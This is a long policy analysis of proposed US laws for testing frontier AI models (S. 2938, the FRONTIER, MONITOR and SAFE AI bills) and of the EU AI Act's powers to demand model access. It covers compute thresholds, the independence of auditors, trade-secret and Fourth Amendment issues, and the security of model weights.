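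The bill's text does not support two promises made about it. The announcement from Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), promised "real transparency", and Blumenthal said the bill would give the public the information needed to benefit from AI while avoiding many of its pitfalls. Under the bill, however, the tests are classified, the reports go to the developers, and the plan goes to Congress. The word "transparency" appears only once, in a provision about the classified outside assessments.

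Congress could publish the plan, and the department might clear a version of a developer's report for release. But companies would be keen to publish only good reports, so outsiders might not see unfavorable results unless a public summary were mandatory.

### Models used only inside the company

Under the bill, to "deploy" a system means to provide access to it "outside the custody of the developer". A company that uses a new model only for its own research has not deployed it, even if thousands of employees rely on it.

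Developers keep some of their strongest models in-house. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed three unreleased models, dating from August, September and November, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model, which Anthropic was already using internally, scored 186.3 on the company's own index of capabilities, compared with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest released model.

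MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), an analysis from a research institute that warns of extinction from superintelligence, strongly supports the bill but criticises it for not requiring companies to disclose a model before training it or using it internally. The Secretary may still be able to ask about an unreleased model, because the duty to hand over materials is separate from the bar on deployment, and a company can become a covered developer just "by taking steps to initiate a training run".

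The company could avoid the duty in two ways. The duty covers systems meant for use in interstate or foreign commerce, and the company could argue that a model built for its own researchers is not meant for such use. The Secretary would also have to know that the model existed, and developers are not required to announce their models.

### The threshold in numbers

The bill's threshold is 10^26 operations. Running together, 25,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach it in about 116 days. When Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the bill, the threshold looked like a reasonable way to single out the largest models.

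In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company had released that year had used less than 10^26 operations, and in many cases considerably less. These included models that had advanced the frontier. The totals include the reinforcement learning that follows initial training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong. S. 2938 would not cover any model below the 10^26 threshold, so the Secretary could not demand its weights, and the developer could release it without joining the programme.

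Anthropic did not identify the models that stayed below the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, who commented on the LessWrong post, suspected that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, had exceeded it. Nesov worked through a case in which Fable 5 needed 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the threshold. He estimated that training methods that became available later in 2026 get about three times as much from the same computing power, so a developer using them could build an equally capable model with 10^26 operations. The bill would not cover this second model because it applies only to systems trained with *more* than 10^26 operations.

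Nesov's figures are guesses, but Kaplan's view is similar. According to 凤凰网, he thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without a single training run above 10^26 operations, even if it did nothing to slow its research. Computing power still matters a great deal, because developers also use it to run experiments and generate artificial training data. The bill does not specify whether any of that computation counts towards the total. A developer might use 10^27 operations to produce data and 5 × 10^25 to train a model on it, and then argue that the model was well below the threshold.

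Biometric Update predicted this weakness when the senators introduced the bill, and an article from the law firm Cravath warned that more efficient training could make thresholds based on computing power less relevant to regulators' goals. These thresholds are appealing because they are easy to apply. A developer can calculate the total computing power before training starts, whereas nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do until it exists.

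To lower the number, the Secretary would have to propose a new definition by rule, and the rule would take effect only after Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. Like a bill, a joint resolution becomes law only if both chambers pass it in the same words and the President signs it or Congress overrides a veto. In the Senate, opponents can usually insist on 60 votes to end debate, and S. 2938 provides no faster procedure. By contrast, under the Congressional Review Act, most federal rules take effect unless Congress enacts a resolution against them.

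The restriction is defensible because the threshold determines who must surrender their weights and who risks the fines, and legislators may not want one official to extend it to small companies. But training methods can change several times before Congress votes, and the restriction could let a large developer avoid a lower threshold by persuading either chamber to do nothing.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10^25 operations, according to 凤凰网. That would cover a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, but not an equally capable one if developers learned to train it with a tenth of the computing power. A more durable rule would let the Secretary designate individual models based on their capabilities, subject to appeal. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the European Union already does something similar, with lower thresholds and a power to designate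 smaller models directly.

### Trade secrets and the Constitution

A developer could object that the government would be seizing its most valuable property. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without fair payment, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that this protection can extend to trade secrets. Monsanto had submitted data about its pesticides to federal regulators. The Court held that disclosing the data could be a taking if Monsanto had submitted it under a legal promise of secrecy, but not if Monsanto had known at the time that the law allowed disclosure, because the company had then accepted that condition in return for permission to sell its product. AI developers would also know the conditions before they submitted anything.

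*Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) supports a challenge to S. 2938. A federal programme made raisin growers hand over part of their crop, and the government argued that they had accepted this by choosing to sell raisins. The Supreme Court disagreed. It held that selling raisins, unlike selling dangerous pesticides, was an ordinary activity, and that permission to do it was not a special benefit the government could trade for property. A challenge to S. 2938 might therefore depend on whether judges considered a frontier model closer to a dangerous product such as a pesticide or an ordinary one such as raisins.

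The growers lost their raisins for good, but a developer would keep its own copy of the weights. It might lose secrecy, so its claim would depend largely on how the department handled the files. Coyle complains that nothing in the bill stops the department from sharing the files or releasing them under the Freedom of Information Act. The worry about release under that Act is exaggerated, because it exempts trade secrets and a separate criminal law forbids federal employees from disclosing them without legal authority.

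The first worry is more serious because the department's national laboratories also work with technology companies, and the bill does not prevent a laboratory from testing one developer's model while collaborating with a rival. A clause restricting the files to people working on the tests would remove most of this risk. Even if a developer won a takings claim, the programme would probably continue at a higher cost, because the usual remedy is payment.

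The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, may cause the bill more trouble. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which hotel owners could be arrested on the spot for refusing to show police their guest registers. The Court held that owners must first have a chance to ask a neutral decision-maker to review the police demand. The rules are looser for "closely regulated" industries, but the Court had recognised only four: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards.

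S. 2938 provides no such review. A developer that contested a request for two months and lost could owe at least $60 million, which might deter it from making a reasonable objection. Congress could fix this by letting a judge rule quickly on a disputed request and suspending the fines until the ruling. The bar on deployment could stay in force, so the developer would gain nothing by stalling.

### Theft of weights from a government store

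If several developers sent their weights to the Department of Energy, one break-in could expose all of them. S. 2938 sets no security standard for the weights and no deadline for deleting them.

The department has guarded nuclear weapons secrets for decades, so it is better prepared than most agencies. But in July 2025, hackers used a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software to get into systems at the department's weapons agency, the NNSA, although no classified information is known to have been stolen.

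The objection is a good argument against storing model weights centrally but a weaker one against giving testers access to them. The bill lets the Secretary request weights but does not require the department to keep a copy. Testers could work on the developer's own computers, provided the developer could not watch their tests or limit their computing time. The present wording leaves the choice to whoever is Secretary, so the bill should require this arrangement except for tests that cannot be done on the developer's computers.

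### Delay and mission creep

Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025), which broke the news of the bill, noted the White House's warnings that regulation could hamper innovation and competition with China. Critics of AI rules generally argue that they slow the technology down and end in regulatory capture. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in August 2026 that it "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of", according to Fortune (2026).

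The delay under S. 2938 could be anything from nothing to several months. The bill sets no waiting period, so a company that answered every request promptly might lose no time. But it also sets no deadline for the department to finish a test or stop asking for material. Anthropic released at least five major models between April and the autumn of 2026. If each had been above the threshold and had waited 30 days for testers, the waits would have totaled at least 150 days. A fixed testing period, after which the developer could release the model unless a court intervened, would make the delay predictable.

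The bill could also favour large companies. Amodei said many of the rules Anthropic had supported exempted companies with low revenue. S. 2938 has no such exemption, and a small developer would find it much harder than Google to spare engineers to answer the department's requests.

Coyle mainly objects that the programme would not stay a research project. The bill gives the department no power to regulate AI developers, but Coyle argues that a duty to hand over information, backed by heavy fines, is regulation in practice and is "certain to morph into an active regulatory effort". The sponsors are open about that aim, since the bill orders the Secretary to recommend licensing. MIRI welcomes that prospect and praises the bill for setting a precedent for imposing costs on AI development.

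Congress would still have to vote for any licensing system and any programme lasting beyond seven years. The programme's remit is more likely to expand because the Act doesn't define "participate", which an ambitious official could interpret broadly without asking Congress. A sentence limiting the word to supplying materials and allowing tests would prevent that.

Hawley and Blumenthal have answered these objections only in general terms. When the bill was introduced, Hawley said Congress must not let national security, civil liberties and labour protections "take a back seat to AI", and described the tests as common sense. Blumenthal said companies had rushed unsafe products to market, often without basic testing. The bill's statement of purpose better answers the charge of premature regulation, with the argument that Congress should have test results before it decides how to regulate. MacKenzie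 reports in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation* that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, made a similar point in support of the bill. None of these replies addresses stolen weights or a developer's right to contest a request.

### Related Senate texts

Mitt Romney and four other senators had earlier proposed putting AI testing in a different department. Their Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, introduced in December 2024, would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The bill focused on biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats, which testers can examine more directly than the loss of competition or jobs that S. 2938 adds. It lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

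Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act in the same week as S. 2938. According to Hawley's office, it would treat AI systems as products and let people sue when one causes harm. It requires no federal evaluation. Lawsuits can force a company to reveal its internal test results, but only after someone has been hurt.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, combined both ideas in a long 2026 draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act (*The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence by Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos Across American Industry Act*). It copies S. 2938's threshold, duties, fine, testing programme and seven-year limit almost word for word, so it has the same gaps. It would also write CAISI into law, in a part devoted to voluntary standards and testing. The government would then have AI testers in both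 the Energy and Commerce Departments, but only the Energy Department's would have legal powers.

Blackburn's draft is stricter about political bias. Companies whose AI systems pose significant risks in fields such as employment or law enforcement would need a yearly independent audit for discrimination based on viewpoint or party. They would have to give the auditor all relevant information and access to the relevant networks and systems, and could not misrepresent any relevant fact. The Energy Department's testers, who would look for signs that a model could escape human control, would get none of these guarantees. Copying the audit clause into the testing programme would fix several omissions in S. 2938's list of materials.

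The Senate referred S. 2938 to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation on the day Hawley introduced it. Legisletter's bill-tracking page, *S. 2938*, lists that referral as the latest action. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on January 3, 2027.

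## The 2026 bills: private auditors, release licences and government evaluators inside companies

S. 2938 assigns AI testing to the Department of Energy but has almost no rules about the testers. Three proposals from the second half of 2026 give more detail on who should examine developers. The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would require the largest developers to hire independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are private auditors licensed by the government. The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, also relies on IVOs but would require developers to get official approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three House members, would place government evaluators inside the companies.

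According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three bills would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to run a system of evaluations, and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates | IVOs | IVOs | Government staff inside the company |
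| Condition for release | No approval needed | Government approval | Model must meet government safety standards |
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat); the July version also had Republican sponsors | Schiff (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Stage in early December 2026 | July version in House committees; Trahan has since revised it | Introduced December 3 | Discussion draft |

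### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the first version with four other members from both parties on July 23, 2026, according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a broader draft they had published seven weeks earlier. Trahan's revised version keeps the IVOs, but Obernolte has not formally joined it. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), details how the IVOs would work.

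The July text covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Such a company must publish a report on each frontier model it releases and tell the government about a critical safety incident within 72 hours. If, over three years, it has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development, it must also publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, and hire an outside auditor each year to check that it follows the framework. A company that has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion must also hire an IVO to judge whether the framework is good enough.

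That judgement is difficult. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A developer has reduced the risk enough if the model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The bill has no formula for weighing, say, faster drug discovery against a one in ten thousand chance of helping someone start an epidemic, so two honest IVOs could reach opposite verdicts on the same model.

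The threshold of 10^26 operations is the same as in S. 2938, and the July text makes it even harder to lower. Commerce officials may raise it by regulation, but only Congress could reduce it. A company that reached the frontier without exceeding it would have no obligations under the bill. Most Claude models released in 2026 stayed below the threshold, as Anthropic's Jared Kaplan disclosed that December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The bill does count computing power used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which makes it harder to stay under the threshold by splitting up the training.

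### What an IVO could demand

A developer must give its IVO "timely access upon request" to unredacted materials, records, staff, systems and anything else reasonably necessary for the assessment. The IVO must also assess risks from models the developer uses only internally. These clauses fill the gaps S. 2938 leaves on staff interviews and internal models. But they do not mention model weights or a version of the model without safeguards, so a developer could argue that neither is "reasonably necessary".

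The developer may impose reasonable, narrow security rules on the IVO, and the IVO must describe any significant limit on its access in its report. The yearly auditors are worse off because a developer may forbid them to take notes or copy documents, much as presidents have done with the eight legislators who hear about the most secret intelligence programmes.

If a developer refuses an IVO, the IVO cannot fine it or go to court itself, but it can refer the matter to the US Attorney General and to any state attorney general who has signed up to receive its reports. They may sue for a court order to comply and a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. A company with revenue of $5 billion over three years takes in about $4.6 million a day, so the maximum daily penalty for one violation would be more than a fifth of that. For a company ten times that size, it would be about 2 percent.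 The court order probably matters more, since a judge can punish a company that disobeys it. Because a judge has to rule before the company pays anything, the bill also avoids the main Fourth Amendment objection to S. 2938.

State enforcement is one of the bill's strengths. A president cannot dismiss a state attorney general, so an administration friendly to the industry could not prevent enforcement by doing nothing. But it could do so by having the US Attorney General sue over the same violations and pursue the case weakly, because the state's case must wait until the federal one ends.

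### Who would design the tests

To become an IVO, an organization must submit a plan with the tests and methods it intends to use and its staff's technical qualifications. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new position, may license the organization only after finding that it is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate. Private bodies would therefore design the tests, and the government would set minimum requirements and approve or reject each plan.

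The nonprofit Fathom promotes this model. A Fathom staff member wrote in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* that they had developed the idea of IVOs a decade ago, and that outsiders now rely almost entirely on what developers choose to tell them. Fathom says it accepts no corporate donations, including from AI developers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* argues that the bill uses specialists' expertise and competition between them, while the Commerce Department sets the licensing criteria.

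Competition could also weaken the tests, because the developer chooses its IVO. The July text sets no minimum contract term and does not stop a developer from replacing an IVO after a harsh report. Suppose one licensed IVO spends two months on an assessment and interviews forty engineers, while another takes three weeks and interviews five. If both plans meet the government's minimum, a developer in a hurry has an incentive to hire the second.

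### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

Like the invented firm with ten days to test a model, an auditor who wants next year's contract may decide doubtful points in the client's favour. Clients may also drop strict auditors, so lenient ones end up doing most of the audits even if no auditor ever changes a verdict.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) measured this effect in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. In Gujarat, India, certain factories had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. The researchers ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants. Some kept the usual system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other people to repeat some measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

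Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in their smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants then cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement came from payment alone. Smoke is easier to measure than the risks of an AI model. Anyone with the right instrument can check a chimney reading, but two teams may disagree about whether a model performed as well as it could in a test. This probably makes the problem worse for AI, because an auditor has more room for judgement and a false verdict is harder to expose.

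The July text contains only part of the Gujarat remedy. For the yearly audits, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the results. An auditor could still be lenient in the hope of another contract. The IVO clauses do not repeat the rule on fees. They leave conflicts of interest to regulations that the Under Secretary must write within 180 days. Those regulations must cover funding and the independence of the IVO's staff and leaders. The bill sets no waiting period before an IVO's engineer may join the developer whose models that engineer assessed. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether IVOs are independent of the industry.

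The Under Secretary may also order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate assessment findings", which would allow something like Gujarat's repeat measurements. But officials can choose never to order one, and nothing prevents the developer from obtaining it from the same IVO.

The licence gives an IVO a better reason to be strict. The Under Secretary must revoke it on finding that models the IVO verified were not safe enough, unless the IVO had reported the flaw and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. An IVO therefore protects itself by reporting flaws in writing. The incentive works only if someone later discovers the flaw, and a model might run for years before that happens.

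The bill removes a different incentive by making licensed IVOs immune from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. Without some immunity, few might apply for a licence, because a small firm could hardly insure itself against a billion-dollar disaster. But the immunity also makes the licensing rules more important, since few victims could hold a careless IVO to account.

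Congress could come closer to the Gujarat system by having the Under Secretary assign IVOs to developers and pay them from a common fund. The July text already makes the larger developers pay registration fees to the government, so a second fee for assessments would add little. Developers would object to paying for an auditor they had not chosen, but factories in Gujarat did pay for auditors assigned to them.

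### What the public would see

Each IVO must send a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. By contrast, OpenAI had to approve METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol before anyone outside could read it. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO how it will respond to any recommendations, and the IVO then has seven days to judge whether that response is adequate.

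Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the whole report. S. 2938 does not require a public summary. But the developer makes the redactions itself, and it may redact to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, personal privacy or its "risk-prevention mechanisms". The last ground is worrying because, if an IVO found that a filter against weapons questions failed one time in five, the developer could redact that figure by arguing that the filter is such a mechanism.

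The developer may redact only as far as reasonably necessary and must describe the type of material it removed and why. The Attorney General or a participating state can ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction, and the Under Secretary must decide within 30 days. An IVO or a journalist has no right to request a review. Under the bill, the reports that officials receive are also exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, so people who distrust both the company and the Under Secretary would have little recourse.

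The clauses on the yearly audit contradict each other. One gives officials a redacted version of the auditor's report, while another requires the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it has redacted.

### Clearances and evaluators who object

The IVO would have to judge whether a model could help someone build a nuclear, biological or chemical weapon. An evaluator without access to classified weapons data may not recognise a dangerous answer. IVOs may hire specialist subcontractors under the same conflict-of-interest rules, but the July text's verification clauses create no procedure for giving outside experts security clearance. CAISI's agreements already allow testing in classified settings, so government staff could do this testing and tell the IVO the result.

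An IVO can object forcefully as an organization. If it learns that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it must report this to the government within seven days. If it decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

An individual evaluator has much less protection. One senior person at the IVO signs each report, and unlike the law on the privacy board, the bill does not require the report to include minority views. An engineer whose superiors had softened a finding could send a confidential incident report to the Under Secretary, since any member of the public may do so. But the July text has no whistleblower clause to protect the engineer's job.

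### The regulator and its emergency power

The Secretary of Commerce may suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. A provisional order can last 45 days and a final one 90, after which the Secretary needs a new finding to renew it. An IVO's warning does not oblige the Secretary to act.

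The Under Secretary, who would write the rules, license the IVOs and decide disputes over redactions, has a fragile position. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on LessWrong, points out that the office rests on a single line in the bill's definitions, under which the Secretary of Commerce appoints the Under Secretary. The bill does not require the Senate's consent, a fixed term or expertise in AI. Such an official could hardly refuse a White House request to treat a developer leniently or harshly.

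### When the duties would begin

Under the July text, the yearly audits would begin one year after enactment and the IVO assessments would begin later. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have to hire an IVO within a year of the day the first one with room for a client receives its licence. If the bill became law on March 1, 2027, and an IVO received its licence on the day the rules were due, developers would have until late August 2028 to hire one. The first report might not arrive until February 2029.

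It could also take much longer, because the bill sets no deadline for licensing the first IVO. An administration could legally postpone the duty indefinitely by finding every applicant's plan inadequate. A fixed date would solve this, with government testers filling in if no IVO was ready.

### The MONITOR Act's release licences

The MONITOR Act also relies on IVOs but gives the government the final decision on each release. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing system that would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach.

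A licence requirement gives developers a stronger incentive to grant access. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that withholds a document can still release its model during the legal dispute. If it needed a licence, it would have to wait until it satisfied the official who asked for the document. The surveillance court has the same leverage over the intelligence agencies, which need its approval.

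The power to refuse is also easier to abuse. A licensing official could act as abruptly as the Commerce Department did with its export directive to Anthropic, and could delay a model for reasons unrelated to any test. Judges can correct this only if the law gives criteria for approval, requires written reasons and sets a deadline. An official might also fail to respond, as the Department of Energy did when it stopped answering the nuclear safety board's requests. If silence counts as refusal, the government can block a model without explaining why, but if it counts as approval, an understaffed office might let dangerous models through.

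Schiff had earlier favoured something closer to the SAFE AI draft. In September, Schiff (2026) wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that putting "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies was one of the most promising suggestions, and wanted legislation to require this of every company. An IVO could station people at a developer, but they would still work for a private firm that the developer had hired.

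### Government evaluators inside the companies

Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before release or internal use. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three proposals. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The draft would also hold developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others.

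CAISI's most unusual power would be to require a company to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to keep a certain level of human oversight over its research. In effect, CAISI could forbid a company from fully automating its AI research. An evaluator who already worked at the company could check compliance far more easily than an auditor who visited twice a year.

The draft largely avoids the problem that Duflo and colleagues measured, because the developer does not hire the evaluators. But evaluators who work alongside a company's engineers every day may come to identify with the company and see its deadlines as reasonable. Some may also hope for a job there that pays several times their government salary.

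Bank supervision gives reason for caution about placing government evaluators inside companies. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York kept teams of examiners at the largest banks, and after the 2008 financial crisis it asked the finance professor David Beim to study its failures. Beim's internal 2009 report described supervisors who deferred too much to the banks, and some of the staff he interviewed spoke openly of capture. The report relied on interviews, so it is much weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment, and it cannot show that examiners stationed elsewhere would have done better.

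The nuclear safety board's resident inspectors are a more encouraging example, because they kept reporting problems through years of working at weapons plants. Their weekly reports were public until the summer of 2026, and engineers at headquarters could review their findings, so an inspector who had become too lenient would have been easier to spot. Evaluators at AI companies could work the same way. The government could also move them to a different company every two or three years and, for a year or two afterwards, bar them from taking jobs at companies they had evaluated. Each new evaluator would need months to learn a developer's systems, but overlapping terms would reduce the disruption.

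On balance, the risk that evaluators come to identify with the company looks easier to manage than an auditor's dependence on its fees. A government can rotate and supervise its own employees, whereas a developer that can dismiss its auditor keeps that power however well the auditor behaves. The greater weakness of the SAFE AI design is its exposure to political pressure. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at CAISI, by then renamed to include "Super Intelligence", had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Evaluators who answered to that office might be independent of the developers but not of an administration that wanted a particular company to succeed or fail.

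Private IVOs have some protection from that pressure, though the Under Secretary could threaten their licences. Congress might therefore use both. Government evaluators would work inside the companies, and an outside IVO, assigned by lot, would repeat a sample of the evaluators' tests so that neither had the only account of what a model could do.

The sponsors first released an outline that promised safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and due process for companies (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The announcement did not cover the evaluators' pay, tenure or later employment, and their independence would depend on these details.

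The Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately after the SAFE AI Act became law, but most of the Act's other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim calls this the draft's biggest problem. The FRONTIER Act's IVOs would take at least as long on the July timetable.

### Two company proposals

OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law in June 2026. It would require evaluations for severe risks, transparency reports and outside audits, but it would not let the government block a model, so a developer could release one that an evaluator had found dangerous. Publicity might discourage that, as might the loss of government customers, since the blueprint also includes what critics call a procurement gate.

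The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the blueprint's most important requirements depend on methods that do not exist yet. It argues that the duties the blueprint lists are really steps in a sequence, with prerequisites that OpenAI does not state. The objection applies to all three bills to some extent. The FRONTIER Act requires would-be IVOs to propose the missing methods, which at least shows early whether anyone has them.

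On October 16, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would not require evaluators to have a licence. The government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The model could therefore remain in use until the government persuaded a judge, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the order comes first and the model stays offline while the developer contests it.

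Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. They had good grounds, because a developer could hire an unvetted evaluator, whose findings would probably be the government's main evidence in court. However, involving a judge early has some merit, given the export directive that Anthropic received in June. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic replied that this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

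### Support, opposition and prospects

The July version of the FRONTIER Act drew wide but qualified praise. *What They're Saying*, published by Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction" but wanted some flaws fixed. Earlier that month, in *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) had judged its predecessor harmful on balance because it overrode so many state laws. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which works on AI auditing, asked the sponsors to clarify some of the audit provisions and to leave state laws in place until the federal replacements were ready. Trahan's office selected these comments, and several came from groups with a stake in outside auditing.

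Others want the government to set the standards itself. In a September 16 letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the Future of Life Institute and other groups asked for binding safety standards written by government, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. The FRONTIER Act mandates independent audits but has no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI draft comes closer to meeting all three demands.

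Industry critics have complained about too much auditing. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quoted one objection to the "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing duties in the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act. The stricter bills are likely to face more resistance.

State laws are another obstacle. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Senate negotiators were working in September on a separate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would override state AI laws. Developers generally prefer one national rule, and to reach an agreement the chambers might have to give up some state powers in exchange for stronger federal ones.

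Congress has passed none of these proposals. In *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, Kelley (2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted a committee to amend the bill and vote on it in September. After the attack on Hugging Face, he also wanted to add rules on containing models. But LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the July version as pending in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3 (Targeted News Service), with only a month left in the session.

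All three proposals face the same January deadline as S. 2938, and their sponsors will probably have to start again in the next Congress. Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to control Congress from January, which should help because Democrats lead all three efforts. The proposals would still need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. Maloy is the only Republican who formally supports any of the three current texts, though Trahan says talks with Obernolte continue.

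## The EU AI Act: a power to demand access to a model

The European Union's AI Act already lets a public authority order a company to open its AI model for testing, as the American bills propose to do. The Act became law in August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. One part covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The strictest duties in that part apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The law presumes such a risk when a developer has used more than 10^25 operations to train a model, a tenth of the threshold in S. 2938. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate models below that threshold. The Commission's AI Office enforces these rules, including against American companies that offer their models in Europe.

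### Documents first, then the model

The AI Office normally starts by requesting documents. Under the current text of *Article 91* of the Act, the European Commission can demand the technical documentation that developers must keep, and any other information it needs to judge whether a developer is complying. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. Officials can choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer first.

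The European Commission's *Article 92* covers access to the model itself. The AI Office may evaluate a model to check the developer's compliance, but only if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, "in particular" after an alert from a panel of scientists, so it can act without an alert. The article sets no minimum level of suspicion. In principle the AI Office could examine every new model with systemic risk if it gave reasons each time, but it has no obligation to examine any.

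Before an evaluation, the AI Office must consult a board of representatives from the member states but does not need their consent. It may also hold another dialogue with the developer, about internal tests and safeguards. The Commission can then request access through an API, the interface that lets other software send requests to a model, or through other technical means, "including source code".

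Article 92 does not mention model weights, so a developer might have argued that it could withhold them. Under the European Commission's detailed rules of July 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access may now include the weights, the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. It may extend to every level of access that the developer's own employees have, which would presumably include a version without safeguards if they use one. The developer must not impose technical limits that would seriously impede the evaluation.

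The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging of what the evaluators do, which keeps the test questions secret from the developer. The Commission must tailor each request to the evaluation's purpose, so a developer could object that a check for copyright compliance, for example, did not require access to the model's weights.

Neither article gives officials an express right to enter a developer's offices or interview its engineers. The nuclear safety board can station inspectors inside weapons plants, but the AI Office has to question developers largely in writing or in a dialogue.

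### The AI Office's staff and outside experts

The AI Office had more than 140 staff in the spring of 2026. Over 40 worked in its safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. They work for the Commission, and the developers do not pay, choose or dismiss them. But they are few for the job. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026). The AI Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

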